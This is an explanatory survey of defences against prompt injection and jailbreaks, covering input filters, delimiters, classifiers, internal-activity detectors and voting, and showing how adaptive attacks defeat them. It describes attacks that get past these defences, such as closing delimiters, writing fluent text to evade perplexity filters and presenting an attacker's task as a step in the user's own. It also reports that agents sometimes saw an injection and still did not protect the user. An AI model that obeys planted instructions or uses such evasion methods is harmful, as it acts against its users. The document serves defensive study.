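# Consensus and self-checking defences against manipulative inputs to AI systems, and where they fail

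## What manipulative inputs are and how defences against them are tested

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which token (a word or fragment of a word) is likely to come next and adding one. A company that builds an assistant on such a model combines its own instructions, the user's request and any material the request concerns into a single sequence, called the prompt. A manipulative input is text or other content that someone creates to make the model act against the intentions of its user or developer. It can come from the user or from a web page, email or document that the assistant opens while working.

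Three kinds of defence are meant to stop such inputs: screening or rewriting the input, requiring agreement among several answers, and having a model check inputs or outputs for manipulation. Many defences looked nearly perfect in the papers that introduced them but did badly once someone made a serious effort to break them. A defence's score therefore means little unless the reader knows how its developers tested it.

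Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older problem that engineers understand well. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for years attackers could type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate slot for data. It computes the next token from everything before it, and a sentence from a stranger's email enters that computation in the same way as a sentence from the developer. Developers can make attacks harder by putting markers around the data or training the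 model to give their own words more weight, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as cleanly as SQL injection was. His argument is about what a model can guarantee, and how often attacks succeed in practice has to be measured.

### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party plants instructions in data that the model processes, so that the model does the attacker's task instead of the user's. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that jailbreaks mostly concern material that is dangerous to the public at large, such as instructions for weapons, while injections hurt particular people, through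 leaked files or emails sent in their name.

In a jailbreak the whole prompt is suspect, but in an injection the user's request is honest, so the defender can check the output against it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the trust boundary between the assistant and the data it reads, not between the user and the model. However, planted instructions need not ask for anything forbidden. For example, sending an email is an ordinary task that is wrong only when the user didn't ask for it, so a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may still comply.

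Product reviews are a convenient example, which *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses. Suppose a shopper asks a shop's assistant to summarise ten reviews of a kettle. Nine come from buyers who mostly like it. A rival seller wrote the tenth, which mixes ordinary remarks with instructions telling the assistant to call the kettle useless. Summarising the reviews is the target task, and calling the kettle useless is the injected task. In the paper's notation, the model *f* receives the user's instruction *s* joined to the data *x*, and *f*(*s* ‖ *x*) normally has the same meaning as a correct response. The attacker turns *x* into contaminated data *x*′ and succeeds if *f*(*s* ‖ *x*′) has the meaning the attacker chose. The rival needs only an account that can post reviews, without access to *s*, the model or the shop's servers.

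Manipulative inputs can do more harm when an assistant is an agent, meaning that it can also take actions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, chat service, bank and travel agency containing planted text meant to make the agent, for instance, send the user's money to an attacker or forward a security code.

### Three places for a check

The shop can screen or reword the reviews before the model reads them. A detector, a separate program or model that labels text as safe or manipulated, might throw out the tenth review, but this works only if manipulation looks unusual. A rewriting step might reword all ten reviews in the hope that the planted instructions stop working, which helps only if the attack depends on its exact wording. David C is wary of the cruder filters, which block known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction.

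The shop can also produce several answers and keep what most of them agree on. This assumes that most answers are clean, which depends on how the shop produces them. If the assistant answers from each of the ten reviews separately, only one answer is exposed to the rival's text. If it reads all ten reviews together and writes five summaries, the planted instructions are in the prompt for every summary. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary voting over repeated answers treats errors as independent, whereas an injection shifts all the answers in the same direction. In one of their cases, four out of five answers carried out the attacker's task.

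The shop can also have a model check the summary once it is written. This works only if the checker doesn't fall for the manipulation that fooled the writer. Debenedetti and colleagues kept language models out of their scoring because an injection that took over the agent might also take over the judge. They instead wrote ordinary code that checks what happened in the simulated bank or inbox.

Another approach limits what an agent may do, whatever it reads, for example by allowing only tool calls that follow from the user's request. Ma and colleagues note that such a defence does not have to recognise an injection, but it does need a clear statement of what the user wants done. Liu and colleagues observe that it does not help an assistant that only writes summaries. In the kettle example, the rival wants the assistant to write a false sentence, which involves no tool call that the defence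 could block.

### What the tests count

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks were tried. Debenedetti and colleagues compute it over 629 cases, each pairing one of their 97 user tasks with an injected task from the same environment. They also report two measures of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects despite the planted text. An assistant that spots the rival's review and refuses to summarise anything has an attack success rate of zero, the best possible, but its utility under attack is also zero.

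Tests of a detector must also measure its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. Because manipulation is rare, even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 100,000 summaries a day and ten of them draw on a manipulated review. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch at most ten real cases. The shop would have to either pay somebody to review every flagged summary or leave about 1,000 shoppers without a summary.

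Tests also need a baseline, because an output can meet the attacker's goal without any attack. One of the nine honest buyers may well have called the kettle useless, and a fair summary might say so. *LongPIBench* (2026) measures this baseline by running each task without any planted text and counting how often the output still meets the attacker's goal. In its paper-reviewing task, that happened 3% of the time for one of the models, compared with 100% for each of six hand-written attacks. The baseline hardly matters there, but it would matter in a task where the attacker wants a fairly common output.

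Success rates from different papers are harder to compare than they look. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take apart a published contest between two jailbreaks on one model, which one of them won by 89% to 31%. The winner had 392 sampled responses to each harmful request and needed only its best one to count. The loser had one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability

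1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*,

assuming the attempts are independent, and a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392. To show how far this goes, Chouldechova and colleagues put plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model of Meta's, fifty times each at a high randomness setting and without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, under a somewhat different judge.

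The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, and its mistakes directly affect the reported success rate. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *e* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will on average be *t*α + *e*(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems against which attacks succeed half the time, scored by a judge that is right in 80% of cases on each. The judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%, and one system looks safer even though both are equally vulnerable.

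### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of attacks written before the defence was known. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), an early benchmark, paired each of seven target tasks with each of seven injected tasks and compared several ready-made attacks on each pair. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries an input, sees how the defended system responds, and revises the input until the attack works or the budget runs out.

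Image recognition researchers learned years ago to distrust static tests. They had built many defences against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them, but the defences kept breaking once attackers adjusted to them. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study that broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues knew this history and intended others to add new attacks to their *AgentDojo* framework, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. According to Nasr and colleagues, developers instead tested their defences against the attacks that came with *AgentDojo* and quickly beat those attacks.

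Nasr and colleagues found that none of *AgentDojo*'s stock attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but 75% of adaptive attacks did. Anyone who had added a useless defence to that model and tested it only on the stock attacks would have reported perfect protection.

Testers must also decide what the attacker may know. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model. With full access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to the input shifts the output. With access to scores, the attacker sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. With access to outputs only, the attacker sees just the finished text, roughly like the rival seller, who can post a review and read the summary. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker with even less information, who sees only the successes and does not know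 which defence is running.

An attacker can know how a defence works without having access to the model. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, give their attacker the defence's prompts and decision rules but not its parameters. This follows Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues are equally strict about computing power. They do not consider a defence secure by any cryptographic standard if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

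### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, did this in October 2025. They tested twelve well-known defences of four kinds: additions to the prompt, training on known attacks, filter models, and hidden tests that rely on a secret. They drew their attacks from four families, which were gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system by hand. For each defence, they picked the attacks that seemed most likely to work rather than running every attack, and they largely followed the original paper's evaluation procedure.

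The human part was an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to plant where the agent would find it, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read the text, and tried again. Shorter successful texts scored higher, which kept people working on a challenge after they had solved it.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In the original evaluations, the success rates for most defences had been near zero. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to disregard planted instructions, rose from a reported 2% on *AgentDojo*'s static attacks to 96% under automated search. Against Circuit Breakers, a training method that defends against jailbreaks, reinforcement learning attacks reached a 100% success rate on a standard set of harmful requests. Filters,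 prompt markings and hidden tests also failed, to varying degrees. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, since their reinforcement learning had sometimes found text that raised the score without achieving anything an attacker would want.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios it shared with the competition, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. These figures are not directly comparable, because a scenario counted as broken by humans if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people had tried, while the search got a single run of at most 800 queries. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. In the challenges for which the paper gives a breakdown, the share that succeeded against undefended agents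 never exceeded 28.8%. The comparison is good evidence that a motivated crowd can break all 29 scenarios, but weak evidence that people are better attackers than programs, and Nasr and colleagues hedge it themselves.

They also state that their figures do not rank the defences. They tested the twelve on different benchmarks and with different attacks, so a defence at 96% may be no worse than one at 80%. They left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted data, because in most of the chosen scenarios an attack on such an agent is bound to fail.

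### How the field responded

USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, accepted the paper by Nasr and colleagues for 2026, and much of that year's work adopts its standard. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests a set of defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The average success rate rises from 21.7% for the strongest static attack on each defence to 41.8% for the strongest adaptive one. *PIArena* (2026) also finds that adaptive attacks succeed more often against nearly every defence it covers, and that defences which work on one benchmark often fail on another. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to agents that browse the web using screenshots. With only ten rounds of revision per page, their attacks got the agent to complete the harmful action in about 92% of cases, averaged over 21 defence configurations.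 The secret-leak experiments in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also use an attacker that learns from its failures.

Some developers now use the method to test their own defences. *AttriGuard* (2026) introduces a defence for agents and tests it with an attack pipeline adapted from that of Nasr and colleagues. It allows 200 attempts per case and then 500, to check whether the success rate was low only because the attacker ran out of tries. The extra attempts made attacks more successful against older defences but not against AttriGuard. This is a much better test than a static list of attacks, although the developers still ran it themselves. For defences that act outside the model, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy in force, and warns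 that the good scores of these newer designs may again be the result of weak testing.

The objections concern the method more than the finding. Ma and colleagues call the twelve-defence study a valuable worst-case test but say it is hard to repeat because people often helped produce the attacks. Their own attack is automated and runs on a small budget. A language model proposes injections and revises them based on how often they succeed. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, five defences had kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero, but the automated attack succeeded more often against four of them. The largest increase was against PIGuard, a detector built for injections, where the success rate rose from 0% to 28.0%. An attack like this can show that a defence is weak, but if it fails, a stronger one may still succeed. Nasr and colleagues had got past PIGuard far more often on other models.

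A second disagreement is about what limits to place on attackers. *AgentSecBench* (2026) tests every defence against the same attack and leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns, because a comparison is meaningless if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives all attacks of the same type the same query limit, because real attackers pay for each query and risk detection when they repeat suspicious ones. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) records queries, elapsed time and computation separately, so readers can apply whichever limit fits their case.

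A claim that a defence cannot be broken should be tested against unlimited attackers, but that is the wrong test for a shop that wants to know which of two filters will give a rival seller more trouble. The shop would presumably notice somebody posting 800 versions of one kettle review, and David C recommends watching for such failed attempts. But query limits protect less than they seem to if the attacker can practise on other systems. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had compromised one agent and showed them unchanged to other agents, without querying those agents first, and the attacks carried over.

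## Screening and rewriting the input before the model reads it

The shop in the kettle example can screen or reword each review before its assistant reads it. The simplest methods look only for particular strings of characters, while the most elaborate use a second language model to find planted instructions and remove them.

### Fixed pattern rules

A pattern rule compares the text with a list of phrases, symbols or formats known from earlier attacks and reports any match. The comparison takes almost no time but is easy to evade. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, point out that an attacker who knows which patterns a filter blocks can avoid them. The list would also have to be very long, because attacks can be varied in many ways. The automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran against eight of the twelve defences they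 tested tried other languages, misspellings, several encodings and formats from program code to poems, without anyone suggesting these. Broader rules would cover more variants but also catch more harmless text, such as a security newsletter that quotes a well-known attack.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how predictable the text is. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens, the filter computes

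log PPL = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold. If every token in a review has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity (PPL) is 20. In a random-looking string each token might have a probability of only 1/5,000, which gives a perplexity of 5,000. Some jailbreaks contain such strings because a program chose the tokens for their effect on the model, and nothing required them to be readable.

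A short string of this kind hardly changes the average over a long text. If an otherwise ordinary 500-token review contains 20 such tokens, its perplexity rises only from 20 to about 25. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores ten tokens at a time and flags the text if any window is over the threshold.

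Jain and colleagues tried both filters on jailbreaks that ended in an optimised string of 20 tokens. They set the threshold at the highest score of any request in a standard list of harmful requests, so all the plainly worded requests passed. On five small open models, no more than 1% of the jailbreaks got past the whole-text filter and none got past the windowed one. However, the filters also flagged an average of 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, respectively. They considered it untenable to drop about one harmless request in ten.

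Jain and colleagues then had the attack optimise for low perplexity as well. Nearly all the resulting prompts could pass the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the jailbreaks worked less often. The researchers took this as a sign that evading such a filter might be hard even for an attacker with full access to the model. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) later showed that perplexity filters can be evaded. A filter again separated ordinary optimised attacks perfectly from natural prompts on three models, but attacks adapted to it had much lower perplexity than the natural prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would have flagged the natural prompts too.

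An attacker who writes in plain language can pass a perplexity filter without optimising anything, because fluent prose has low perplexity whatever it asks for. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three short examples scored by GPT-2, an early language model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has 237, although they mean opposite things. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the first sentence's perplexity to 1,045 without changing its meaning. Such a filter could therefore flag an honest buyer who types badly and pass a rival seller who writes well.

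*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern in tests of Google's Gemini models with text planted in emails. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter may add almost no computation, since the model computes the necessary probabilities anyway.

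### Paraphrasing and retokenization

A paraphrasing defence uses a language model to reword the text while keeping its content. Retokenization keeps the words but divides them into different tokens, so that "kettle" might reach the model as two or three fragments. Both methods assume that the attack depends on an exact sequence of tokens, so that changing the sequence will break the attack but not an honest request. Some later defences rely on the same assumption, making random edits to several copies of a prompt and taking a vote over the answers.

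Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the paraphraser and found that paraphrased instructions work well in most settings but sometimes lead to worse answers. They therefore suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged. A false alarm would then make the answer somewhat worse instead of leaving the user without one. The loss of quality also depends on the text. A reworded kettle review is probably still good enough to summarise, but a reworded contract, program or account number may be useless. Each paraphrase also requires an extra run of a language model.

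The assumption often fails against prompt injection, because a planted request in plain English means the same thing after a faithful paraphrase. Liu and colleagues grouped paraphrasing and retokenization with several other ways of preparing the prompt, and found the group only marginally effective. It did worst against optimised attacks, even though rewording should disrupt those most.

### Marking the data and repeating the request

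Other methods leave the content unchanged and try to show the model which part of the prompt is data. A developer can put delimiters, such as a pair of unusual symbols, around the reviews and tell the model not to obey anything between them. Or the developer can repeat the user's request after the reviews, so that it comes last in the prompt.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) developed the idea at Microsoft in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Spotlighting comes in three versions. The simplest puts delimiters around the data. Datamarking replaces every space in the data with a special character, so that "boils very fast" becomes "boils^very^fast" and each word is marked as data. Encoding converts the data with a standard scheme such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode.

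Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents containing variations of one simple attack, meant to make the model return a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, and just telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiters halved the rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to zero. In a question-answering task, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

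Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, although it may not suit program code, where spaces can matter. Encoding badly hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance because the model made decoding mistakes, while GPT-4 mostly handled it. Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters alone, because an attacker who learns which symbols the developer uses can insert a closing symbol and make the planted text appear to be outside the data.

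Wang and colleagues repair this weakness by picking the delimiters at random for each request. Suppose the attacker knows the whole list of *n* pairs but has to guess which one is in use. Let *q* be the average chance that the attack works despite a wrong guess. The attack then succeeds with probability

*P* = 1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · *q*.

With 100 pairs and *q* = 5%, *P* is 5.95%. Almost all of that comes from *q*, so lengthening the list helps very little. In tests with 1,200 attack samples based on 12 known methods, the attack success rate was 1.8% for GPT-3.5, 1.9% for GPT-4, 4.3% for DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% for Llama 3. The defence added only 0.06 milliseconds per request. But the tests were static, and Wang and colleagues estimated *q* from variants of known attacks. An attacker can raise *q*, however long the list is, by planting text that works without closing the delimiter.

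Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and request repetition on *AgentDojo*'s simulated workplace tasks. They report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks found by adaptive search succeeded at least 95% of the time against both methods. The 1% rate was for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to disregard planted instructions. Without any added defence, static attacks succeeded against that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%.

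The success rates of adaptive attacks vary too. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 69% with request repetition, against 75% with neither. Spotlighting made a clear difference, at least against a search limited to 800 queries, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a search with more queries would get past it. They also describe the version they tested as using delimiters, which Hines and colleagues advise against, so their result is weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding.

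Request repetition assumes that planted text works by distracting the model from what the user wants. One successful attack in the study presented the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's own. If the model treats the task as such a step, repeating the user's request gives it no reason to refuse.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier scores how likely a text is to be manipulated. Developers usually start from a small BERT language model, which processes a whole text at once, and train it further on harmless prompts and known attacks. PromptGuard from Meta, PIGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI were all built this way. Google offers a proprietary service called Model Armor. The application owner chooses the score above which the classifier flags a text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

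Nasr and colleagues placed each of the four in front of several models. The table below gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and their adaptive-attack results for GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Request repetition | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
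| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the classifiers and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The Protect AI figures leave out a few injected tasks that the detector made impossible, so they somewhat overstate the attacker's success. With PIGuard, the agent completed only 39% of its tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether PIGuard would keep its advantage over the other classifiers at an acceptable false positive rate.

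The search had access to the detector's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage that a rival seller would lack. However, human participants in the competition produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors without relying on such scores.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, tested several of the same classifiers on six collections of harmless text and eight of attacks. They were introducing a competing detector, so they had an interest in the outcome. In their tests, PIGuard flagged only 0.7% of harmless texts but missed 70% of attacks. It did almost the reverse on *AgentDojo*, where it stopped every static attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The two tests use very different text. Part of the explanation may also be that an agent reads several documents per task, and one false alarm can spoil the whole task. If errors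 were independent, a 5% false positive rate would produce at least one false alarm in 40% of tasks with ten documents. A detector's published error rates may therefore poorly predict how it will perform on somebody else's documents.

### Why the words alone are not enough

Many of the successful attacks looked like notes about office procedure. According to Nasr and colleagues, they were not obviously harmful and did not appear to override the user's instructions. A classifier could have flagged them only by also flagging a lot of ordinary correspondence.

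Whether an assistant should act on an emailed request depends on who wrote the email and what the user asked the assistant to do, and a classifier that receives only the text has neither piece of information. For example, a request to forward an invoice to the accounts department may come from the user's manager, who sends such requests every week, or from a stranger who has supplied his own address as the department's. The two emails can be identical except for that address.

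Harmless data also contains many instructions. A kettle review may tell other buyers to descale the kettle before first use, and a manual is mostly instructions. Hines and colleagues describe "accidental" injections, in which an assistant carries out an instruction written for a human reader. Detectors that look for any instruction in the data will flag these harmless texts, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their own detector does this.

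The opposite problem is manipulation that contains no instruction to detect, such as a false review written by the rival seller. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a benchmark of attacks on web agents in which existing detectors did much worse against attacks without explicit instructions.

### Language models that remove planted instructions

A larger language model can consider more of the context than a small classifier. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses such a model to find and remove planted text from the data before passing the rest to the assistant. If this works, the shopper still gets a summary of the honest reviews. In the paper's own tests, with PromptArmor running on OpenAI's o4-mini, an agent completed 76% of user tasks under attack, compared with 64% for an undefended agent.

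Detection quality depends heavily on the model used. With GPT-4.1, PromptArmor wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless inputs and missed 0.13% of attacks. With the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 11.24% and 15.74%. When Zou and colleagues tested PromptArmor on their own collections, it flagged only 1.3% of harmless texts but missed 46% of attacks on average, and 93% on one collection. On two existing benchmarks of more varied attacks, it missed 12% and 13%. The attacks and conditions differed between the papers, so neither paper's miss rates are a dependable estimate for a new application.

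PromptArmor is also slow. Zou and colleagues measured about one second per text, compared with roughly a hundredth of a second for the small classifiers. Because the model that looks for planted instructions has to read them, an attacker can try to mislead it too.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to use after a detector has raised an alarm. The method splits the contaminated data into segments that each keep to one subject, then finds the segments that contain planted instructions, and finally those that contain data planted with them. In the tenth kettle review, this data might be invented test results that the planted instruction tells the assistant to use. Removing only the instruction would leave the invented results in the text.

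An investigator can use PromptLocate's output to work out what the attacker wanted, and the shop can use it to recover the uncontaminated part of a document. Jia and colleagues report that it is accurate on eight existing and eight adaptive attacks. But PromptLocate runs only on data already known to be contaminated, so it can't help if the detector misses an attack. Liu and colleagues found both PromptLocate and PromptArmor only marginally effective.

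### Reading the model's internal activity

A detector can also examine a language model's internal state as it processes the text. Each of the model's layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to follow instructions must represent the presence of an instruction in those numbers, even when it doesn't act on the instruction.

PIShield runs the data once through an open model, by default Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and takes the numbers for the last token at one chosen layer. It converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the data contains an injected instruction. Zou and colleagues set the weights using 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with inserted instructions, and chose the layer that gave the best results on texts held back from training. No layer worked well in the version of the model before it was trained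 to follow instructions, which supports their reasoning.

PIShield doesn't need the model to generate an answer, so it takes only 0.033 seconds per text. A shop whose assistant runs on a closed model can still use it by first passing the reviews through a small open model. In tests by Zou and colleagues, PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts and missed 1.4% of attacks.

Zou and colleagues also gave an attacker full access to the detector and had a program optimise the planted text both to evade detection and to make the assistant comply. PIShield missed at most 2% of these attacks. The test was narrow because the program used only a gradient-based method, with 100 rounds on 100 samples from each of four collections. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on the text. Zou and colleagues did not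 try a text-based search or human attackers.

Gupta and Tembey, of Operant AI, reassessed five ways of reading a model's internal activity, including PIShield. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Unlike most earlier tests, theirs separated the attacks that worked from those that the model ignored. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

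PIShield did better on attacks that failed. It scored 0.898 for failed attacks and 0.637 for successful ones on Qwen, and 0.980 and 0.821 on Gemma. Attention Tracker, an earlier method, did better on attacks that succeeded. It measures how far the model's attention (how strongly each token draws on the others) shifts from the user's instruction to the planted one. It scored 0.949 for successful attacks and 0.691 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.887 and 0.636 on Gemma.

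Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield detects the presence of an injection, while Attention Tracker is closer to measuring its influence. A blatant injection produces a strong signal that an instruction is present but is easy for the model to reject. A subtle one may produce a weak signal and still change the answer. If this is right, a detector can have a low overall miss rate and still be poor at catching the attacks that change the answer. This is consistent with a study of a small model that they cite, in which a detector had flagged 634 steps where an agent met an injection. In 47% of those steps, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to protect the user.

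Attention Tracker is not ready to replace the other detectors, though. In tests by Zou and colleagues, it flagged almost every long harmless document and missed 55% of attacks. Gupta and Tembey set no alarm threshold, so their results do not show how many false alarms it would raise in use.

Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that their study has limits. It covers two fairly small models and one prompt format, and they adapted the detectors to fit that format. PIShield, for instance, normally examines the data alone but here received it together with the user's task. Some of the attacks were adapted to the models, but none to the detectors. The paper also cites studies in which detectors of this type had partly learned to tell one collection of texts from another, or to respond to a text's length and the position of the planted passage. A detector that relies on such shortcuts can get excellent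 scores in a test and fail on new data.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The shop's detector raises 1,000 false alarms a day at a false positive rate of 1%, and one case in 10,000 is contaminated. If the detector catches 99% of the contaminated cases, it raises about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about ten, or one in 100, are real.

In general, if π is the share of contaminated documents, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

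*d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π)).

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of real alarms.

The next table applies the formula to the average error rates measured by Zou and colleagues, again assuming one contaminated document in 10,000.

| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed | Seconds per text | Real alarms |
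|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 10.1% | 75.9% | 0.012 | 1 in 4,200 |
| PromptGuard | 40.3% | 8.7% | 0.012 | 1 in 4,400 |
| PIGuard | 0.7% | 70.2% | 0.013 | 1 in 240 |
| PromptArmor | 1.3% | 45.9% | 1.044 | 1 in 240 |
| Attention Tracker | 32.8% | 55.3% | 0.038 | 1 in 7,300 |
| PIShield | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.033 | 1 in 52 |

PromptGuard's 40% is hard to reconcile with the *AgentDojo* results, where it barely affected the agent's work. Part of the difference may be due to different versions, since Zou and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 release and the competition organised by Nasr and colleagues used PromptGuard-2.

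How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to inspect each one, even PIShield's false-alarm rate means about 50 wasted inspections for every useful one. But the shop could leave all flagged reviews out of the summary, and losing one honest review in 200 would do little harm. An email assistant can't leave out flagged messages as freely, because the user may have asked about one of them. For people whom attackers single out, a much larger share of documents may be contaminated, so a larger share of alarms would be real.

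### Cheap filters against simple attacks

Nasr and colleagues still see a use for detectors, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In their tests, PIGuard reduced the success rate of static attacks from 30% to zero on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 35% to 1% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but PromptGuard left both rates almost unchanged.

A filter can also make an adaptive attack take more attempts. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found its first successful attack after a median of 13 attempts without a defence, 30 with Protect AI's detector and 46 with PIGuard. A program can make 46 attempts very quickly, but a rival seller has to post each one as a public review.

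Most such filters run in a few hundredths of a second or less, so their main drawback is false alarms. Jain and colleagues suggest reducing the effect of false alarms by not discarding flagged prompts outright. The application can instead pass them to another defence or use repeated flags to identify malicious users.

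## Voting over altered copies of one prompt

A paraphrasing defence rewords a prompt once, so it fails if the attack survives the rewording. Other defences randomly alter many copies of the prompt, run the model on each copy and go with the majority. These defences still work when the attack succeeds on a few copies, provided that it fails on most of them.

### Randomized smoothing for images

The idea comes from research on adversarial examples in image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, protect a classifier *f* with random noise. The smoothed classifier *g* adds noise to many copies of an image *x*, labels each copy with *f* and returns the most common label:

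*g*(*x*) = the label *c* with the highest Pr[*f*(*x* + noise) = *c*],

where the noise follows a normal distribution.

Suppose a function *f* labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". If an attacker changes the pixels by much less than the noise does, the noisy copies of the changed photograph look almost the same as before, and *f* still labels most of them "cat". This reasoning leads to a certificate, a proved lower bound on how often a defence holds under stated assumptions. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives a general form of the guarantee that holds for any function *f*. The defender needs a limit on the size of the attacker's change but needn't know anything else about it.

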